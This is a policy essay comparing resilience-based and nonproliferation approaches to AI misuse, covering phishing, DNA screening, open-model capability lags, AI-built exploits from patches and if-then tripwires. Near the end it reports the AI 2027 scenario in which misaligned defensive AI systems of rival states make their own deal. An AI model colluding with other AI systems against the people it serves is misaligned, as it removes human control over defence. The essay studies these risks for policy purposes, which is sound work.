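Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences against misuse outside the model because whether a request is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password. The criminal scans social media for personal details, picks a target, asks a model to write a friendly email, and later uses the password to get into the company's systems. A marketing department might ask for the same email. The email is dangerous because of how the criminal combines it with the other steps, but the model receives only the request for the email.

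If a model refused to write persuasive emails to avoid helping criminals, it would also fail its honest users. The developer could give the model more context, such as the user's browsing history, but this would break the basic security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and create another store of private data to steal.

An email filter works better against phishing than a model's refusals because it examines the message where the attack happens. Browsers can also warn people about fraudulent websites, and employers can train staff to recognise tricks. Companies built these defences against human criminals, and the defences work much the same way when a machine has written the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the point where someone tries to buy the materials. They still see some use for refusals, which reduce biased or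 harmful answers and discourage casual misuse.

The argument is strongest for requests that have many innocent uses. Very few people need step-by-step help producing a dangerous virus, so a filter on that subject blocks fewer legitimate users than a ban on persuasive emails would. Software security work is closer to the phishing case, because a company looking for flaws in its own code asks much the same questions as an intruder.

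Defences outside the model also have to keep up with it. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victims have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organisations often have to test an update before installing it, and many updates require taking systems offline. Meanwhile, the patch helps attackers work out what the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, the model built eight working attacks from each set. Each Windows attack took less than six hours.

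Open models can now do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Patching is still the right response, because the flaw remains until someone fixes it. But updates protect a hospital much less than they used to if it takes weeks to install them.

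### The case against nonproliferation

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium is hard to make and hard to build a bomb without, so inspectors can try to control it. AI has no similar bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known and states can afford the computing power. Controls on AI would therefore have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper.

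In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the controls would have to keep growing. Training the best model of the day costs more each year, so a government can follow the frontier by watching a few large companies. But the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, and what once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, not the best model. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

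The latest measurements support the claim that open models are only months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the general ability of open and closed models on December 3. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

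In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry measured it for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two models released by June 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged one of those two models, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

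The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would give them more warning than the public dates suggest. But all these estimates are under a year, so restricting closed models alone cannot keep an ability scarce for long.

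Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation would concentrate the market. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access to leading models that safety research needs.

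The AI Futures Project finds this unconvincing. It asks whether a government tightening sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The two sides have different shocks in mind. Many independent models limit the damage from a flaw in one of them, but a dangerous capability is easier to withdraw quickly when there are few suppliers.

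The group also says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and thinks almost nobody in AI safety wants that. It expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones and would concentrate regulation on companies. The American government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

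### Using the months before a capability spreads

Toner agrees with the supporters of nonproliferation that AI could help terrorists cause mass casualties, but she would make different use of the delay between a dangerous ability's appearance at the frontier and its spread. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

In cybersecurity, governments could use the buffer to help power and water companies rework their defences, to get the newest AI tools into widely used security software, and to plan for recovery from a major attack. In biology, they could tighten screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

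She would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers can modestly delay the spread, for instance by keeping a new frontier model's weights private while defenders prepare. Better forecasts would let defenders start preparing earlier, which is why she values uplift trials. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Used this way, a capability threshold serves as a warning to everyone who has defences to build, as well as a trigger for one developer to protect one model. Even a company that publishes its models' weights can give defenders a head start. In August 2026, Z.ai let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked it as the best open model for cybersecurity.

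A few months are enough to give security teams a new tool, but probably not to pass a law and equip thousands of hospitals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's models were breaking in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

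Toner accepts that the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats emerge at once. She also limits it to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

### Policies that produce evidence

Scholars who hold the evidence-first view have their own programme, and much of it concerns finding out more. In July 2025 Bommasani, Narayanan and eighteen others set it out in the journal *Science*. They want governments to:

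- encourage testing before release, including by outsiders who disclose who paid them and how much time and access they had;
- require major developers to tell the public, as well as officials, about their safety practices;
- monitor the harms that AI causes after release;
- protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test a model's safeguards in good faith;
- strengthen defences elsewhere in the chain, for instance among suppliers of biological materials;
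- help experts establish what they agree on.

The fourth item matters because researchers often have to break through a model's safeguards to test how strong they are, and many companies' terms of service forbid this. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour that would protect such work if the researchers followed agreed rules and reported their findings responsibly.

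Casper and colleagues, who criticised the evidence-first view, published a list of fifteen policies in February 2025. They too want risk assessments, outside testing, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would also require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and to document their computing power and shutdown procedures. Courts could then compare one developer's documents with those of its peers.

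The critics would require so much documentation because companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help someone suing the company. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen policies and the United States only one, a national AI institute. Nobody had adopted the comparison in court. California has since required incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

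The *Science* article endorses "if-then protocols that map evidence to policy responses", which governments already use in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. It argues that people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still work together on how to respond if it does. This is almost exactly Karnofsky's argument for if-then commitments, and Narayanan, the best-known critic of catastrophic forecasts, coauthored the article.

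The evidence-first view is therefore compatible with the if-then form. Its supporters can still object to what developers put into it, such as an "if" that a company may treat as met because it cannot rule out that the model has an ability, or a "then" that affects only the model.

### The weapons tripwire, rewritten

Karnofsky's tripwire takes effect when a model could give a novice a substantial chance of making a catastrophic weapon, and it requires the developer to restrict the model and secure its weights. A version that waited for evidence and relied more on resilience might apply if either of two things happened:

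- a randomised laboratory trial found that novices with AI completed a harmless stand-in for weapons work significantly more often than novices with only the internet;
- a national authority confirmed that someone without specialist training had used AI to complete a real step towards a biological weapon.

Within 60 days, developers would have to block that kind of help in the models they host. DNA suppliers would have to screen every order and check who was buying. Health agencies would expand disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

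The error rates of the two versions depend on the tests behind them. Imagine 100 models, 20 of them dangerous because they could help a novice. For Karnofsky's version, suppose that developers use the quick test from the earlier example, which 95 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones pass, and that every pass triggers the safeguards. For the new version, suppose that each dangerous model doubles a novice's odds of success and that researchers run a trial like Active Site's, which had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Suppose also that the trial wrongly finds a benefit 2.5 percent of the time.

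| | Karnofsky's version, with quick tests | Evidence-triggered version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, usually before release | Months for a trial; an incident comes after someone has already tried |
| Cost | Mostly on the developer and its legitimate customers | Mostly on suppliers and taxpayers, with some benefit against natural outbreaks |
| False alarms | 48 of the 80 harmless models | 2 of the 80 |
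| Missed dangers | 1 of the 20 dangerous models | About 13 of the 20 |

A larger trial would miss fewer dangerous models but would cost more and probably take longer. Which version is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The 48 false alarms may be tolerable if each leads only to a narrow filter that few customers notice, but not if each leads to a ban on release.

The difference in speed matters because open models trail the leading ones by only about three months in general ability. Active Site's participants had eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results appeared months after they finished. If the lag stays the same, an open model may match the tested model before the results are out. Restricting the original model would then achieve little, but screening DNA orders would still make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. Evidence that arrives this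 slowly is therefore better suited to triggering defences outside the model than restrictions on the model itself.

Those defences take time to build, however, so it makes little sense to wait for a trial before starting on the ones that are worth having anyway. A better rule would start cheap measures at once and reserve triggers for expensive or intrusive ones. Suggestive evidence might be enough to bring in identity checks on people who order DNA, while large-scale vaccine preparation or limits on a model's release would need strong evidence. Under that rule, Active Site's trial would probably have triggered the identity checks but not the stronger measures, because its pooled results favoured AI but its main measure showed no significant difference.

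The second trigger needs a definition of an incident. The *Science* paper points out that there are still no precise standards for who must report harm from AI, what they must report, and to whom. Suppose a supplier stops a suspicious DNA order from a student who has been following a chatbot's instructions. Someone has to decide whether the order was a step towards a weapon or part of a badly planned experiment.

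The new version also needs a legislature to act, because a developer can promise to hold back its own model but cannot guarantee that DNA suppliers will check their customers or that health agencies will buy masks.

### Where resilience could fail

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this dependence on many actors is one reason resilience seems unappealing. In the United States, Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and organisations across the country would have to act on what they learned. They call the government's record on this "underwhelming" and blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have built up over decades. They can see why restrictions on AI companies look tempting by comparison, since the president can impose some of them alone and the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

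A resilience plan is clearly broader than a set of capability thresholds, but governments may fund far fewer defences than the plan includes, and it is fairer to compare thresholds with the defences they will fund. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nonproliferation could fail all at once. If a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences ready.

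Another problem is that some harms occur before there is evidence of them. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted the damage first, and the prediction gave people a reason to look for it. The rewritten tripwire also depends on a prediction, since nobody would run an eight-week trial of novices growing cells without first suspecting that AI might help novices make weapons. An evidence trigger makes a policy rely less on the threat model, but someone still needs a threat model to decide what to measure.

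The AI Futures Project adds that some preparations take decades. Its example is antibiotic resistance, which doctors could have slowed by prescribing more carefully long before resistant infections became common.

Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI, and point out that Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software. The AI Futures Project's most serious objection is that if the defenders' and the attackers' AI systems are both misaligned, "there is no defense". In the worst part of its *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China rely on misaligned systems to protect them from each other, and the two systems make their own deal.

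Protective masks and lists of dangerous DNA sequences would still work in that case, because they don't depend on an AI system's aims. Cybersecurity is more vulnerable. Defenders could follow the two camps' joint statement and treat every system as possibly misaligned, for instance by having people check each fix an AI proposes. But those checks take time, and a model can turn a published patch into an attack within hours.

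### What both sides accept

The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" because so many of their recommendations match its own, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay adds auditing and safe harbours for safety research as measures that people on both sides support.

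Views on timing also partly overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Toner supports short delays for the same reason. She has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to hold back open releases by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models, and let defenders adapt first. She thinks they would be more credible if they explained this, because listeners otherwise assume they want permanent control.

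Most of the agreed measures produce information that would help someone decide whether the "if" part of a commitment had come true, but they don't specify the "then" part. Screening DNA orders is an exception. Toner suggests it, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend it, and Karnofsky accepts that tight control of DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible even with expert advice.

Despite this agreement, the federal government has taken little action. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal measures on transparency, auditing or safe harbours. The White House has since set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open models.
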